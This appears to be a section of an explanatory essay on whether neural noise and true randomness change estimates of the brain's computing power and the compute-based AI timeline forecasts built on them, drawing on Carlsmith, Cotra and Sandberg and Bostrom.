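Special hardware that generates true randomness could still be worth its cost if neural networks learned better with it. Jordan Bird and colleagues (2020) tested this by setting networks' initial connection strengths with random numbers from either a quantum processor or an ordinary pseudorandom generator. They trained 25 networks with each source on each of four tasks. The quantum numbers gave higher average accuracy on all four, by 0.02 percentage points for handwritten digits, 0.1 for recognizing accents, 0.92 for small colour photographs and 2.82 for classifying mental states from brain recordings. In a second test with decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions, the quantum versions did worse on two tasks, by 0.12 and 0.28 points.

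These differences could easily be due to luck. If networks trained with the same source typically differ by 5 points, the averages of two groups of 25 will differ by 2.82 points or more about one time in twenty. With six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one difference would be that large.

Raoul Heese and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful test that accounted for bias in quantum hardware, which often produces slightly more 0s than 1s or the reverse. An apparent benefit might come from this bias and not from true randomness. They compared biased and unbiased quantum numbers with biased and unbiased pseudorandom ones, again for setting initial connections, and found no statistically significant differences.

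When Extropic's researchers ran two standard sampling methods with random bits that their first test chip generated from thermal noise, the estimates were consistent with those from a software pseudorandom generator. A practical drawback of physical noise is that a program using it cannot repeat a run exactly, whereas one using a pseudorandom generator can do so from a saved seed. Palmer found that some of his fellow climate modellers disliked the idea of noisy supercomputers for this reason.

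## What follows for AI forecasts based on computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computation the brain does and then work out when a computer that can match it will be affordable. If noise helps the brain compute, these forecasts have to account for it. The size of the adjustment depends on whether a computer can imitate the noise and, if so, how many operations that takes.

### From synapses to a date

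Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based early AI forecasts on when an affordable computer would match the brain's operations per second. But the computer also needs the right software. Today's AI developers get that software by training a network, which takes far more computation than running it afterwards. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

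Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mainly relies on counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. One FLOP is enough to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the higher figures allow for more complicated effects. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His separate estimates for learning and for deciding when neurons fire fall in roughly the same range.

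Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. These figures estimate how much computing power should be enough, and a cleverly designed machine might need much less.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would change the world profoundly. One of her estimates of the computation needed for training was the amount a brain does as a person grows up. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would have done 10^24 operations. Her other estimates were larger, and the largest was the computation that evolution used to produce human brains. According to Epoch AI, she gave these estimates a combined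 weight of 90 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. After allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending, her median date was 2052.

A simplified example shows how the brain estimate affects the date. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10^22 operations in three years, which is 10^18 per dollar. A developer with a billion dollars could afford 10^27 operations. If training takes 10^30 operations, and a dollar buys ten times as many every five years, the developer can afford it in 2035. If training actually takes 10^31, the date moves to 2040. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, also estimated that a tenfold increase in the computation required would add about five years.

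### What the estimates assume about noise

Carlsmith guessed that the random release of transmitter would add few FLOP/s to his estimate. The number of packets that a synapse releases follows a simple probability distribution, which a program can sample with little computation. He also suspected that synapses are unreliable mainly because reliable ones would use more resources, and noted that most neural network models leave this randomness out.

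Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness of its synapses in some more complicated way. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per event leaves some room for this possibility. Cotra's forecast relies on Carlsmith's analysis, so it largely inherits his treatment of noise.

Sandberg and Bostrom discussed randomness because critics had objected that computers are deterministic and brains are not. They answered that a simulation can include noise, and that pseudorandom noise should work as well as true randomness if the generator runs long enough before repeating itself. The exception would be a brain that depends on "hidden variables", a hidden pattern in what looks like noise. They found no evidence for this and rated it "very unlikely" that copying a brain would require true randomness.

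### One random number for each synaptic event

Neither report includes an estimate of how many operations the random numbers would add to the total. Suppose a program decides separately, for every spike that arrives at a synapse, whether the synapse releases transmitter. Each decision requires one pseudorandom number and one comparison with the release probability. The xorshift generator takes six operations per number, so each decision takes seven. At 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, the decisions would add roughly 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^15 operations per second.

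Whether this is a lot depends on how much other work each event takes. The table also includes Philox, which takes about 25 operations per number, and an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* reports that he expects sampling the release of up to ten packets, to 8 bits of precision, would take about as much energy as one FLOP.

| Method | Extra operations per event | Total if an event takes 1 FLOP | Total if an event takes 100 FLOP |
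|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's estimate | 1 | 2 times as high | 1% higher |
| Xorshift | 7 | 8 times as high | 7% higher |
| Philox | 26 | 27 times as high | 26% higher |

The random numbers therefore matter only if everything else about a synapse is extremely simple. Even then, Philox would raise the bottom of Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well inside the range. The table also overstates the added computation, because it counts shifts and comparisons as full FLOPs although they take less energy.

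Drawing one random number for many synapses, as described earlier, would reduce the extra computation further. At the top of the range, the average neuron receives 10,000 events per second, or 100 in each hundredth of a second. Tracking their variance takes one extra addition per event, and one draw then covers all 100, so randomness adds a little over one operation per event instead of seven.

Random failures could even save computation. If a synapse releases transmitter on one spike in five, the program may be able to skip the rest of the work on the other four. If the random decision takes seven FLOP and the rest of the work takes 100, each spike would take 27 FLOP on average. The saving would be smaller if the program also had to track how each failure changes the synapse.

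### If every ion channel needs its own noise

A program needs much more computing power if it has to simulate the random opening and closing of individual ion channels. The standard equations for the currents in a spike, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, describe the average behaviour of many channels. Carlsmith estimates that they take 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond simulated. Simulating 10^11 neurons, each treated as a single unit, would then take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into 10,000 compartments, as Sandberg and Bostrom do in one of their estimates, raises this to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

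To add channel noise, the program could randomly draw the number of channels that open or close in each compartment. If this takes three draws of 20 operations each per step, it adds 60 FLOP to the 120. The program could instead make a separate random decision for every channel. Assuming a million channels per neuron, the brain has 10^17 channels. At 10,000 steps per second and seven operations per decision, the decisions alone take 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

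| What the program simulates | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events, at the top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 1.07 × 10^17 |
| Each neuron as one unit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 compartments per neuron, with channels in groups | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| 10,000 compartments per neuron, with every channel separate | 1.2 × 10^21 | 8.2 × 10^21 |

Most of the increase comes from the finer detail. Going from whole neurons to compartments multiplies the computation required by 10,000, while noise multiplies it by less than seven, even when every channel gets its own random number. Finer detail also accounts for most of Sandberg and Bostrom's most extreme figure, 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. That figure is based on 10^25 molecules, 10^15 steps per second and 1,000 FLOP per step, so one more random number per step would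 add only a few per cent.

Noise in the brain would greatly increase the estimate of computing power only if a program had to simulate the brain in much finer detail because of it.

### How far each possibility moves the date

The next table shows how the answer would change a forecast that starts from Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that every factor of ten moves the date by five years.

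| What turns out to be true | Change in the brain-compute estimate | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| A seeded generator is enough | Between 7% and 8 times higher | Up to about 5 years later |
| A program must simulate each channel's noise | About 8 million times higher | About 35 years later |
| Noise limits the brain's precision | Perhaps 100 times lower | About 10 years earlier |
| The brain has a source advantage | No number of operations is certain to be enough | None, unless the machine has a physical noise source |

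The evidence for the seeded generator is already good. The detailed simulation of rat cortex described earlier used a pseudorandom generator for its synaptic noise and reproduced the irregular activity. The best further test would be whether a simulated network with pseudorandom synaptic noise can perform a demanding task as well as the animal does. The eightfold increase applies only if a synaptic event otherwise takes a single FLOP.

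To show that the noise of individual channels matters, researchers would need a different experiment. They would have to replace that noise with a simpler random source of the same average size and find that the network did its task worse. That result seems unlikely. One extra spike soon changes the activity of a large part of a network, so a brain that depended on the exact pattern of its channel noise could hardly behave consistently. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that thought does not break down when noise shifts the timing of spikes.

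Christiano suggests testing any method of estimating the brain's computation on a computer chip, where the right answer is known. Carlsmith's example is a chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP for every transistor at every clock tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can do only about 10^14. Christiano adds that the method should not count the physical processes that occasionally make a transistor give the wrong value. Counting every ion channel in a brain may overestimate its computation in the same way.

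Forecasts of brain emulation put more weight on fine detail than AI forecasts do, because an emulation has to reproduce how a brain works, not just perform the same tasks. A model from the Future of Humanity Institute samples the required level of detail from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 10^22 FLOP/s.

Noise could also mean that the estimate is too high, because a noisy system cannot use very precise numbers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a neuron's voltage carries 6 to 7 bits of precision, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic is enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP. Lower precision means each operation needs less computing hardware, but it doesn't change the number of operations. Sandberg and Bostrom write that if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable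 from something the brain might have done.

A computer would need fewer operations to match the brain if the brain uses many neurons to represent one quantity reliably. Suppose each of 100 neurons represents the speed of an object with an independent error of 20 per cent. Their average has an error of 2 per cent, and a computer can store the speed more precisely than that in one 8-bit number. If all 100 neurons connect to another group of 100, one connection in the computer could replace 10,000 synapses. The table's figure of 100 is more cautious because real groups overlap and their neurons often do several jobs.

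Carlsmith reports that recordings and models support the idea to some extent. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. Carlsmith said that with more time he would have investigated this possibility first. But much of what looks like noise is information about something the experimenter did not measure, such as movement, so some of the apparent redundancy may be useful. To settle this, researchers would have to replace groups of neurons with a few numbers in a working model of a brain area and check that it still performed its tasks.

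A source advantage would also undermine the estimate. Carlsmith's figures are supposed to be large enough for a machine with the right software, but if the brain needs true randomness, a machine with only a pseudorandom generator might fail however fast it was. A physical noise source would fix this unless the noise contained hidden variables. Sandberg and Bostrom rate the difficulty as "medium to profound", depending on whether it does. Evidence for a source advantage would have to be a task that a network does reliably better with thermal noise than with several cryptographic generators. No such task is known, so this possibility should get only a small part of the 10 per cent that Cotra reserved for estimates being far too low.

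### Energy changes the price of an operation

Using noise to save energy would not change these operation counts, but it could make the operations cheaper. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second on 700 watts. At that rate, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 350 watts, about 18 times what the brain uses. Palmer described a millionfold gap because he compared the brain with a supercomputer that does far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 350 watts costs 3.5 cents an hour, so a chip that used noise to cut power use by 90% would hardly affect whether people could afford to run the system.

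Energy matters more at the higher estimates. At 10^17 FLOP/s, electricity would cost $3.50 an hour. A simulation of every ion channel would need about four million H100s and 2.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of three nuclear reactors.

Training also requires electricity, which at the H100's peak efficiency costs about $10,000 for 10^24 operations and about $10 billion for 10^30. A tenfold energy saving would make no difference to a forecast based on 10^24 operations, but it could bring forward the date in a forecast based on 10^30. The noisy chips described earlier would have to save that much energy in training, and so far their makers have mostly estimated savings for generating pictures or text.

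### What forecasters use now

Brain-based estimates were once central to this debate. In 2021, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* called Cotra's method the best available way to reach a best guess, though less trustworthy than models of Covid's spread. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, the blog's author, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that he thought the method was most useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

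Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra was right to predict that networks would keep improving as developers trained them with more computation. But a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Progress has therefore been faster than her brain-based forecast implied, whereas one would expect it to be slower if the forecast had left out an important resource.

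Forecasters now rely more on measurements of what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR tests models on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people a known amount of time, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, has been growing exponentially, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate when models will complete tasks that take people weeks or months.

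This kind of forecast does not use an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so an error in the allowance for noise would not affect it. But the trend may slow, and success at software tasks that someone can check may not carry over to the rest of what people do. Brain-based estimates are still useful as a rough check on whether today's computers are powerful enough in principle. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is about 20 times the 10^24 operations that a brain does in 32 years at Carlsmith's best guess.

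### What existing systems show about noise

The abilities of current AI systems are better evidence on whether intelligence needs true randomness than any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. They already count against an advantage for true randomness over pseudorandomness in learning and choice. Each program that an AI system writes or theorem that it proves with pseudorandom numbers is another task that does not require true randomness, which leaves fewer tasks where it could give general intelligence an advantage.

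This evidence does not show how much computation the brain does. An AI system may use far more operations than a brain for the same task, or fewer.

People still learn from much less experience than AI programs do. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played five games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, roughly 50,000 times fewer.

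Noise is one possible explanation for the difference in learning, but evolution has also prepared the brain for its environment, children see and touch the things they hear about, and the brain may use a better learning algorithm. The experiments described earlier suggest that noise during training can help a network adapt to new conditions, but they used pseudorandom noise, so a digital machine can have the same benefit. To show that brains learn faster because their noise is truly random, researchers would need a network that learned from fewer examples with physical noise than with a good pseudorandom generator. The tests with quantum random numbers described earlier showed no reliable benefit of this kind.
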